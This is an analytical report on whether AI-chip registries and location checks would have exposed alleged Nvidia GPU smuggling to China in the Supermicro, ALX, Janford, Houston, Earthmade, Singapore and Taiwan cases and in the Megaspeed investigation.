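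It is unclear whether the December ruse fooled BIS. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in a March 2026 letter that the scheme had deceived federal authorities as well as the company's compliance team. The Department of Justice describes only an attempt to pass the inspection. BIS had asked for shipments to stop four months before the visit, so the officer may well have arrived suspicious. A failed power-on test would by then have been valuable mainly as evidence, because the real servers had already gone. It could have given investigators proof on the day of the visit, three months before the indictment.

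### Insiders who control the records

Liaw was a senior vice president for business development and a board member, and Chang was a general manager in the office that many of the servers passed through. If a registry had relied on Supermicro to enter the buyer, the site and the supporting documents, the people accused of falsifying that information could have been the ones supplying it. The entries would have been wrong even though they were complete and consistent with each other.

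Reviewing more paperwork does not solve this. In 2024, after Supermicro's outside auditor resigned, a board member led an investigation that examined 11 export transactions. It found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut points out that, according to the dates in the court records, the alleged smuggling was under way during the investigation. The 11 transactions may not have included any of Company-1's. Even if they did, the files could have contained the false leases.

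The problem may also extend beyond the people prosecutors charged. A second board investigation that ended in August 2026 found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, but Supermicro disciplined or dismissed other employees for breaking its policies. According to Circuit Magazine, they worked in sales, technical support and business development, not compliance. Supermicro has not said how many there were or whether they had anything to do with Company-1. Still, sales and support staff would normally tell a registry where a customer had installed its servers.

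Asking the data center to confirm the site would help if its staff are honest. In a separate case over Supermicro servers, prosecutors in Taiwan have charged several men with breach of trust and forgery. Focus Taiwan reports that one of them is a project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out space for servers. If these allegations are true, a registry could have received a false address from the seller and a false confirmation from someone at the data center.

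A server maker's employees would find it harder to alter records that Nvidia creates. Nvidia can keep the list of genuine chips and their keys, and the chips' replies can go to Nvidia or BIS without passing through Supermicro. But Supermicro still decides which chips go into which server and which customer receives it, so an employee could falsely list a missing chip under an innocent customer's name. That would work until the customer checked its own entries, so a registry should let buyers see and dispute what sellers have listed under their names.

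The value of tracking would also have depended on who received an alert and who could close it. If Nvidia had sent Supermicro a list of chips that were not reporting and asked for an explanation, the request could easily have gone to Liaw or Chang, who knew the customer best. Prosecutors allege that the two men worked to remove the holds that Supermicro's compliance team had placed on Company-1, and shipments resumed after the pauses of October 2024 and April 2025. The hold that BIS requested in August 2025, however, was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment seven months later.

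## What would tracking have revealed in the shell-company cases?

The other cases prosecutors have charged are smaller than Supermicro's, and in most of them the alleged smugglers bought through a shell company or a small reseller. In three or four of the seven cases, a registry would probably have flagged the buyer before the last shipment. Location checks would have added less, because agents seized many of the chips before anyone installed them, and some of the others were too old for Nvidia's current software.

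These verdicts assume the same rules as for Supermicro, with a first location check due within 90 days of delivery. They also assume the rules were in force before the first shipment and covered sales inside the United States.

The verdicts on the registry in the ALX, Janford and Houston cases depend on the assumption that it covers domestic sales. If it left them out, the verdicts would mostly change from yes to no. In all three cases, an American company bought the chips and then exported them itself. The computer maker Lenovo, which supplied chips in the Houston case, told The Wire China that its sale was "a standard U.S. domestic sale". The March text of the Chip Security Act would not cover a sale like that. Chipmakers would probably build location checks into every chip, since they can't know which ones will leave the country. But nobody would have to register a sale from North Carolina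 to Texas, and a smuggler who labels the chips "adapters" won't register the export.

### Buyers with no obvious use for the chips

ALX Solutions, of El Monte, California, opened shortly after the United States began requiring export licenses for advanced chips in October 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang used the company between October 2022 and July 2025 to export GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors announced the charges in August 2025, up to 34 months after the first alleged shipment.

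One defendant appears to have been convicted since. Clough (2026), in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, reported in January that a Chinese national had pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to a conspiracy that matches this one. The sentence was a year and a day in prison (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

A registry should have caught ALX fairly early. If its roughly 1,600 H100-equivalents were all H100s, they would have filled 200 servers and needed about 2 megawatts of power. ALX would have had to declare a site for them, and a small office or a freight forwarder's warehouse would not have been plausible. ALX could have invented a data center for the first few shipments, but by the tenth, anyone reading the entries would have seen that it kept buying chips for customers who never confirmed receiving them. The chips would also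 have started missing location checks 90 days after the first delivery. Most of the shipment dates are not public, so it's unclear how many chips an early warning would have kept from being diverted.

Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, was an even less plausible buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes it as a front that never took part in a real estate transaction. Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025. They allege that the group sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, and received more than $3.89 million from China to pay for the scheme. Agents stopped two further exports, the first of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the second of 50 H200s. The charges, which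 are unproven, came at most 13 months after the first alleged export.

The US attorney, Greg Kehoe, asked what a Tampa realty company was doing "sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand", according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. A registry would have let someone ask that question when Janford first bought chips. But prosecutors allege that Brian Raymond, who sold the chips through his Alabama electronics company, was part of the conspiracy, so he had little reason to ask it. Someone outside the deal who could see the buyer's line of business would have had to raise it. The group could also have easily avoided suspicion by setting up a company with a more suitable name.

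Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, cited Janford as a reason to require location verification, The Edge Singapore reported. It is a weak example because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software doesn't support the A100, and the newer chips never reached China. A location check might have helped if agents had missed the last two exports, but they caught both through ordinary enforcement.

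### Relabeled chips in Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, the Houston investigation, involved about 7,000 H100 and H200 chips that Alan Hao Hsu agreed to buy from Lenovo for about $160 million. He used his company Hao Global, which The Wire China describes as a shell. Hsu paid $53 million of the agreed price, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

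The Wire China reconstructed the orders from court papers:

- **October 2024:** Hao Global ordered 60 baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold up to eight GPUs each, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States. In November, a courier took the boards from North Carolina to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. The real buyer was in Shenzhen.
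- **January 2025:** Hao Global ordered 300 more baseboards for $55.6 million. Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user, but the buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company.
- **February 2025:** BIS agents detained a shipment from this second order in Atlanta.
- **March to May 2025:** The network moved chips through warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN". The export filings described the goods as adapters bound for Canada, and they probably went on to China.

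At eight chips a board, the first order contained 480 chips. They would have missed their 90-day deadline in February 2025, the same month that BIS stopped the Atlanta shipment, so BIS would have learned little from the alert that it did not already suspect. A registry could have helped four months earlier if it had required the supposed American end user to confirm the purchase. Hsu might have found an accomplice to confirm it, but the accomplice would then have needed a site with about 600 kilowatts of spare power.

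Hao Global also collected more GPUs from its supplier's distribution center on March 14, according to Fox, weeks after the Atlanta detention. BIS may not have warned the supplier, or agents may have let the shipment go to follow it. If the supplier hadn't been warned, a registry could have fixed the problem cheaply. BIS could have put a hold on Hao Global's entry, and any seller recording a new sale to the company would have seen it. The Atlanta detention may explain why agents were already investigating the network when a tip led them to the New Jersey warehouse in May.

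Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, 11 months after the first shipment. Prosecutors later charged Fanyue Gong, who allegedly ran the relabeling, and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly sent staff to inspect goods that agents had already secretly detained. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 the judge delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

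### A reseller with a real business

Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, would have been harder to pick out. Kovar found that its website offered a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and that the company appeared to resell several Nvidia products. A company like that has an ordinary reason to buy servers and ship them to customers abroad.

Prosecutors allege that Lui and others sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, after giving US manufacturers false information about the end users. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced his arrest on October 1, 2026, about three years after the alleged scheme began. The charges are unproven.

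According to MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million in January 2024 and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that they contained controlled GPUs. In March 2024, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

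If that is true, a government official had the most important fact about this shipment two and a half years before the arrest. The public accounts don't explain why the co-conspirator sent the email or whether the official told anyone in Washington. A location check would have produced weaker evidence, and later, because the 27 servers would have missed their first deadline by about June 2024. But the alert would have gone straight to whoever ran the system. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024, so there was probably still time to stop some shipments.

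A registry would have had little to flag in the order for 27 servers, which need only about 270 kilowatts. The total is more suspicious because, at the same price per server, $176 million would buy about 625 servers, which need more than 6 megawatts. The two Malaysian companies would have had to declare sites with that much power, and an inspector could have visited those sites.

### An order that sellers stopped themselves

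Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried to buy servers for China in the names of two Thai companies, but never received any. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order to a California hardware company for 750 servers, priced at about $170 million. Six hundred of the servers contained controlled chips, for a total of about 4,800 chips at eight per server. English certified that the servers were not for China and transferred over $20 million as partial payment.

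The plan began to fail in January 2024, when English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about a compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and said it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chipmaker then tried to verify the Thai end user and could not. The sale fell through, as did a second order in April for 500 servers in another Thai company's name. Prosecutors filed complaints in March 2026, 29 months after the first order, and the allegations are unproven.

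This is the best evidence in these cases that a seller can catch a false buyer with emails and a few questions. It also exposes a gap in the usual registry design, which records chips and their owners but not abandoned orders. If English had taken his second order to a different seller, that seller could have searched the registry and found nothing. Adding failed end-user checks would close the gap, although BIS would need a way for wrongly listed companies to clear their names.

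### The cases in Singapore and Taiwan

In Singapore, two men, Woon and Wei, are charged with deceiving Dell and Supermicro about who would receive servers bought in 2024, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. It puts the alleged fraud at $250 million and the servers in the wider case at over $390 million. Prosecutors brought the first charges in early 2025, at most about 14 months after the first purchase, and charged a fourth defendant in April 2026. The charges are unproven.

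The servers allegedly went from Singapore to Malaysia. If they stopped in Johor, just across the border, a location check might not have been precise enough to show that they had left Singapore. If they went on to China, they would have stopped responding to checks or, less likely, responded from China.

A registry could also have helped the prosecutors. Singapore's law minister has said the country will not tolerate false representations about where goods are going, and offenders face up to 20 years in prison, according to ACSS. A registry entry is a representation of this kind, with a name and date attached, so a false entry could support a fraud charge even though Singapore's prosecutors have no power to enforce US export rules.

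Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on August 24, 2026, over 130 servers containing Nvidia's recent B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. This may be the case against the Chief Telecom project manager, in which someone at the declared site could have confirmed a false entry.

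The B300 is a Blackwell chip, so these chips could have signed their replies. If the other 56 servers were running where their owner had declared them, a network fault would not easily have explained why those 56 replied and 74 never did.

### The verdicts

Except for the guilty pleas in Houston and Los Angeles, this table is based on allegations. "Missed replies" means only that the chips would not have responded.

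| Case | First shipment to charges | Would a registry have flagged the buyer? | Would a location check have flagged the move? | Would either have come before the last shipment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Up to 34 months | Yes, after a few shipments | Yes, through missed replies | Yes, probably both |
| Janford Realtor | Up to 13 months | Yes, at its first purchase | No: the A100s were too old and agents stopped the rest | Yes, the registry |
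| Operation Gatekeeper | 11 months to Hsu's guilty plea | Probably, if the end user had to confirm | Only for the first 480 chips | Yes, the registry; the location check only around the first seizure |
| Lui and Earthmade | Roughly 3 years | Not at first, but later from the total | Yes, through missed replies | Probably both, by some months |
| Order for 750 servers | Nothing shipped | Perhaps, but the sellers' checks were enough | No | Nothing to stop |
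| Singapore servers | Up to about 14 months | Unclear | Perhaps not in Malaysia; yes beyond it, through missed replies | Unclear |
| Taiwan B300 servers | Unclear | Unclear, especially if the site's staff helped | Yes, through missed replies | Unclear |

The registry is most useful against a buyer that is implausible or keeps ordering. Its main advantage over a seller's own checks is combining purchases from different suppliers. The Singapore defendants allegedly deceived both Dell and Supermicro, and Lui is accused of giving false documents to more than one manufacturer. The total purchases may have been implausibly large even if the amount each supplier sold looked reasonable.

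The declared destination was much less informative. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore appeared valid when the goods left, because neither destination required a license at the time. A registry that checked only the declared country would have passed most of these shipments.

Location checks would provide their best evidence when someone in China installs a chip and leaves it connected to the internet. The public record doesn't show that this happened with any of the chips in these cases. A buyer who knew about the checks could have blocked them, so the table counts only missed replies.

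### Seized goods and resold chips

Many of the chips in these cases never ran after the smugglers bought them. Agents in New Jersey detained about $30.3 million worth of hardware, including 91 baseboards of H200s. A baseboard has no processor that can run an operating system, so it can't respond to a location check until someone installs it in a server. Until the 90 days had passed, a system based on location checks would have treated these boards like any others awaiting installation.

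A registry would have been more useful after the seizure. According to Fox, agents found only one invoice and two bills of lading in the warehouse, and they recovered the bills from discarded packaging. The invoice named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s, and the bills named a retailer in Massachusetts. Agents also found 23 baseboards whose model they could not identify because the labels had been altered. With a suitable server and a registry, they could have powered the boards, read the chips' stored identities, and looked up each chip's last recorded owner. This might also have revealed other suppliers that the smugglers had used.

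Resale makes this kind of tracing less reliable. The Janford chips allegedly went from Raymond's company to Janford, then to other front companies in Malaysia and Thailand, and then to China. If Janford had reported nothing, investigators who found a chip in Shenzhen would have traced it back to Tampa but not to the companies in between, though Tampa would still have been a good place to start.

The Janford defendants allegedly looked for customers in China before placing orders, according to Fortune (2025). A shell company that buys to order has no reason to hold stock, so its chips could be in China within weeks. A 90-day deadline works against a scheme that lasts for years, like the one alleged at ALX, but a smuggler who makes two large shipments and closes the company can finish before the first alert.

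### Chips shipped before any tracking duty

No tracking law covered the chips in these cases, because they all shipped before one existed. The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement may not start until about the end of 2027, and it would not help locate the smuggled chips already in China.

The larger problem may be the untracked chips now in lawful use elsewhere. Their owners will eventually sell them, and smugglers can buy them secondhand. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and the Janford defendants allegedly found buyers for it in China more than four years later. If untracked chips sold in late 2027 stay in demand for as long, smugglers could have a supply until about 2032. These older chips would need more power for the same work, but Chinese buyers who can't get new ones may accept that.

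The Act's March text could apply to an old chip when its owner resells it abroad, but it would rely on the seller to install the software or report the sale. A smuggler would do neither, though an honest data center in Malaysia might comply.

Governments could fill part of the gap by building a registry retroactively from sales records. Nvidia knows which chips it sold to each server maker, and the server makers should know their first customers. Many records of later owners would be missing or out of date, but the registry would still help investigators identify the first owner of a chip found in China. It could also reveal companies like ALX that bought many chips but never had anywhere to install them.

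### Who paid and who knew

Payments were among the strongest evidence in several of these cases, and neither kind of tracking would have recorded them. ALX received payments from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. In the Houston case, Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on January 15, 2025, and Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit of the same amount two days later. A bank could have noticed that pattern before Lenovo shipped any boards from the order.

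Payment records were less revealing in Earthmade's case, because its $176 million came from Malaysian companies, as a bank would expect if the customers really were in Malaysia. A missed location check might have been the better clue, and combined with the payment records it would have been stronger evidence than either alone.

Prosecutors also have to prove that a defendant broke the rules willfully, and they have relied heavily on messages and witnesses to do so. In the 750-server case, Zheng allegedly told Kelly, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", because it would attract the US government's attention. A worker in the New Jersey warehouse told an undercover agent that he was changing the labels for "export purposes". Agents found messages on the ALX defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

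Investigators could use a registry to find both Raymond and Lenovo, but they would need other evidence to tell whether each seller was a conspirator or a victim, because the registry entries would look the same either way. Raymond is accused of knowingly supplying the Janford group. Lenovo says Hsu deceived it, and The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that the company took part in the scheme.

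A chip's location also cannot show whether moving it there was illegal. The US government now allows some H200 sales to China, so an H200 located in Shenzhen today could be there under a license. Investigators would also need to know when it arrived and who was allowed to have it. The policy change has complicated the Houston prosecution as well. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that the judge ordered the Justice Department to give the defense internal White House communications about the policy, and had indicated that a refusal would warrant dismissing the case. He withdrew the demand in mid-June.

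## What could tracking have settled in the Megaspeed investigation?

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in Southeast Asia. US investigators have suspected it of diversion since 2024, but prosecutors have not charged it, so there is no indictment to test tracking against. The case is still useful because tracking might just as easily have cleared Megaspeed as incriminated it.

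### The official chronology

The US dates below come mainly from the November 17, 2026 joint statement by the Departments of Justice and Commerce. The Singaporean dates come from *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs.

- **2024:** Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring finds suspicious activity.
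- **February 2025:** Singapore's police and customs service open their own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about server purchases.
- **May 2025:** Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On June 24, BIS agents carry out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore's police also interview her that day and impound her passport.
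- **After the June check:** The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation.
- **February 2026:** Singapore's police conclude that they have too little evidence that Alice Huang committed an offense over the declarations. They warn her for knowingly giving them inaccurate information about her role, return her passport and bar her from coming back.
- **November 23, 2026:** Commerce files a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List.

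The joint statement announced no charges, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed none as of December 1. Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed and six people in November. In the Entity List rule, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, rather than finding that diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

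Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said it complies with US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has opened an internal investigation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told House committees in a prepared statement on December 1, 2026, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge."

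*Nvidia CEO draws GOP rebuke after 12-hour grilling* (Curi, 2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Jensen Huang had answered most questions, including ones about Megaspeed's business model, with "I don't know" or "I don't recall". If Mast's account is right, the qualified statement above is weak evidence about where the chips are.

### How many chips, and how many at the sites

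Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg made this count from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator. More than half of the GPUs were Blackwell chips, and Nvidia had reportedly seen only a few thousand of those.

Epoch AI infers from Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that 111,000 H100-equivalents are missing. If the missing chips were all B200s, that would be about 44,000 chips, or roughly a third of the imports.

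US officials had also noticed that Megaspeed's imports exceeded the capacity of its disclosed data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, and Blackwell servers draw more, so running 136,000 chips would take at least about 170 megawatts and some very large buildings.

But both numbers in this subtraction are uncertain. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' customs records. Nvidia's staff could count only what was there when they visited, and a chip waiting for its data center to open would look missing in any count of working machines.

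Some evidence suggests that chips sat unused, but it comes from officials quoted in the press and is not in the joint statement. Tom's Hardware relays a New York Times report that BIS inspectors visited a Malaysian site in late 2024 and found servers still in sealed shipping crates when they should have been running. Megaspeed may have been about to send them to China, or it may have bought them before it had anywhere to plug them in, which was a common problem in 2024.

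### What tracking could have answered

Suppose that from January 2024 Megaspeed had been subject to the rules assumed for the Supermicro case, which require a first location check within 90 days of delivery.

| Disputed question | Registry | Location check | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips did Megaspeed receive, and who sold them? | Yes, if every seller reported | No | At each sale |
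| Were the chips at their declared sites? | Only what Megaspeed declared | Yes, for chips that replied | About three months after delivery |
| Did the missing chips go to China? | Only if someone found one there | Probably not, since they would stay silent | Perhaps never |
| Were Chinese customers using the chips remotely? | No | No | Never |

The registry would have been most useful for providing a reliable total, because it would list each chip once, however many borders it crossed, whereas customs records count shipments. Commerce could also have looked up the sales as soon as it became suspicious in 2024. Instead it asked Nvidia in May 2025, 5 to 16 months later, and Nvidia may not have known about every indirect sale.

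Location checks would have helped during the investigation. Any chip delivered by late March 2025 would have been due to respond to a check by the time BIS agents visited on June 24. The checks would probably not have started the investigation any earlier, though. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in volume only around the end of 2024, so most of the disputed chips probably arrived after Commerce was already suspicious.

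Those replies could have been strong evidence in Megaspeed's favor. A reply that reached a Singapore server in under about 19 milliseconds would rule out mainland China, at least for the Blackwell chips, which can sign their replies. Jakarta is about 900 km from Singapore, so a chip there could reply in 9 milliseconds on a perfect route. If 130,000 of the 136,000 chips had replied within the 19-millisecond limit every month, the allegation of large-scale smuggling would have been very hard to sustain.

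Missing tracking reports would have been more suspicious at Megaspeed than at a company that claimed to be storing servers, because a cloud company earns money only from chips that are running. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, leaving 44,000 chips idle would mean about $64 million a month in lost revenue. A delayed data center could explain the idle chips for a while, but a company with that many would have little reason to keep importing more.

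If the crated servers were new in December 2024, their first replies would have been due by March 2025. Regular replies after that would have largely settled the suspicion about them. If no replies had come, BIS would have had a reason to go back to Malaysia three months before its June check.

A list of silent chips could also have improved the June check. Neither government has published a count from it. The check seems to have taken place in Singapore, where police interviewed Alice Huang the same day, but the ministry says the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market. If so, the agents may have had few servers to inspect. The list, with the building declared for each chip, would have shown them where to go next, though they would have needed Malaysia's cooperation to enter.

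### Customers and owners in China

Press accounts often conflate two allegations about Megaspeed: that it sent chips to China, and that it rented chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. Renting chips this way can be lawful. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Crypto News Navigator, relaying Bloomberg, says Megaspeed leases capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites.

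Location data would at least have let investigators separate the two allegations. If a chip kept replying from Malaysia, it had not gone to Shenzhen, so investigators could have ruled out smuggling for that chip and asked which customers were using it. To answer that, they would have needed Megaspeed's contracts, payments and account records.

They would also have needed to know who controlled Megaspeed, because such remote service can be unlawful if a company provides it on behalf of a Chinese company, as The New York Times noted. According to Thairath Online, Megaspeed began as an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, which sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company that Alice Huang controlled. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

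A registry would have correctly named Megaspeed as the chips' owner, but that would not have helped much. Commerce could require buyers to name their ultimate owners, but someone would still have to check the answers against company records in several countries, and some of those records are not public.

### The handover to the Justice Department

According to the joint statement, the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 check and is working with BIS. The statement gives no date or reason for the handover.

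Unnamed officials gave The New York Times a fuller account, which Public Trust Tracker summarizes. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce paused its work on the case at the Justice Department's request.

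*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) pairs the two events in its headline, but their order doesn't establish that the lawyer's intervention caused the halt. A request from prosecutors is an ordinary reason for another agency to pause, and Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

Tracking data could not have settled which agency should lead or whether Nvidia's approach was proper. It might even have made the handover riskier. If the monthly alerts had gone to Commerce while its investigators were standing aside, someone would have had to make sure prosecutors received them too.

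### The delay over the Entity List

Commerce listed Megaspeed 17 months after the end-use check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay, saying that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favored listing for months (Deccan Chronicle, *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed*, 2026). "Commerce has the pen," he said (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026). On November 16, President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it."

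*US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on two unnamed sources, that Bessent pressed Lutnick about the listing in the White House Situation Room in early November and that Lutnick did not immediately commit to anything.

The formal procedure makes the delay harder to understand. According to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury adds companies by majority vote. If the Treasury took part, it would form a majority with State and Defense. But Commerce chairs the committee, and the public accounts don't establish whether the committee voted before November 2026.

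More evidence probably would not have shortened the wait by much. Under another rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the committee needs only reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts", to believe that a company poses a significant risk. It does not have to prove that a chip reached China, and BIS did not claim to have proved it when it finally listed Megaspeed. A list of 40,000 chips that were not reporting their locations would have made the delay more embarrassing and perhaps shorter as a result. But if Bessent is right, most of the agencies involved were already convinced.

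The delay may have let Megaspeed import more chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that the imports continued after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips. The chips may have come from resellers or from orders that Nvidia's partners had already accepted. A registry could have identified the sellers within days of each sale, but someone in government would still have had to tell them to stop. The government now does this through the Entity List, because BIS presumes that it will refuse any license for sales to Megaspeed.

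### What Singapore asked for

Singapore's police were investigating whether the servers had left Malaysia for somewhere else, contrary to the declarations in Singapore. Location checks address almost exactly this question. The police needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended up. They also wanted information from Supermicro, which supplied servers, but the ministry says the company gave limited cooperation.

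Singapore raised this with US authorities on July 7, 2025, and has repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025. By November 12, 2026, it had received "limited information or assistance" about Supermicro. The joint statement five days later did not address the complaint. US prosecutors may have had a legitimate reason to withhold material, since they were building their own case against people at Supermicro, but they have not given one publicly.

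The two governments also describe the June 2025 check differently. The US says BIS carried it out with Singaporean law enforcement. Singapore calls it a voluntary check and says that was when it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed. Both accounts could be true if BIS asked for help only shortly before the visit, but Singapore would then have spent four months investigating Megaspeed without knowing that the US was investigating it too.

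A registry would have held much of what Singapore wanted, including who sold each server and where the buyer had promised to install it. But if BIS or Nvidia kept the registry, Singapore would have had to ask Americans for that information as well. Location records might have been easier to get. The trusted server for chips in Malaysia would probably have been in Singapore, so police might have been able to obtain its logs under local law.

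Police would have had enough time to use tracking checks. Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months, long enough for any chip delivered before June 2025 to miss several checks. Missed checks could have helped police establish whether the declarations were false, although they would still have needed other evidence of what she knew. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on November 24, 2026, that the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). By then Huang had been out of the country for nine months, and none of the six other people under investigation had been in Singapore since the investigation began.

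## Can tracking detect Chinese companies using chips remotely?

Tracking can't detect remote use directly, because a chip's location and ownership don't change when a Chinese company rents it. Suppose a data center in Johor declares 5,000 chips and rents all of them to a company in Beijing. The chips reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, as they would if the customer were Malaysian. An inspector finds 5,000 chips with the right serial numbers, and the registry lists the right owner. These records are accurate but don't include the customer. Megaspeed's reported rentals to Alibaba could have passed all of these checks.

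More frequent or more precise checks would not detect remote use, because the delay test times the link between the chip and the trusted server, and the customer reaches the data center over a different link. Fleet Intelligence's power readings can show that a chip is busy, but not whose work it is doing.

### How Chinese companies have used chips abroad

The largest well-documented arrangement involves ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes 500 racks of 72 chips each, which Aolani would own and operate. Reuters relayed a cost of more than $2.5 billion, when Aolani had only about $100 million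 worth of hardware. ByteDance wanted to use the chips for AI research outside China and to serve customers worldwide.

Nvidia said the arrangement was legal as long as the cluster complied with US export controls. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* points out that ByteDance could not have had the same chips shipped to China, because even the Trump administration's relaxed rules excluded them. The reports describe a plan, so Aolani may not have installed all the chips before the rules changed in November.

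Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data for building AI models. The engineers reportedly used rented servers, which did not in itself breach US rules. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. An agency monitoring internet traffic between China and Malaysia for signs of remote use could have missed this if the data was carried by plane.

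Some Chinese companies bought chips through subsidiaries abroad and ran them remotely. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites an anonymous source's guess, given to the South China Morning Post, that they bought hundreds of thousands of chips this way. A single guess is weak evidence for a figure that large, but BIS was worried enough about the practice to issue guidance about it on May 31, 2026.

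The legal status of those purchases was unclear. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), companies have needed a license since November 2023 to export advanced chips for any entity with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever that entity is located. In January 2025, the Biden administration moved much of that requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, the licensing rule that Liaw allegedly rushed to beat in the Supermicro case. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the new rule. Some companies apparently concluded that the older requirement had also ended, and BIS took a year to tell them that it still applied.

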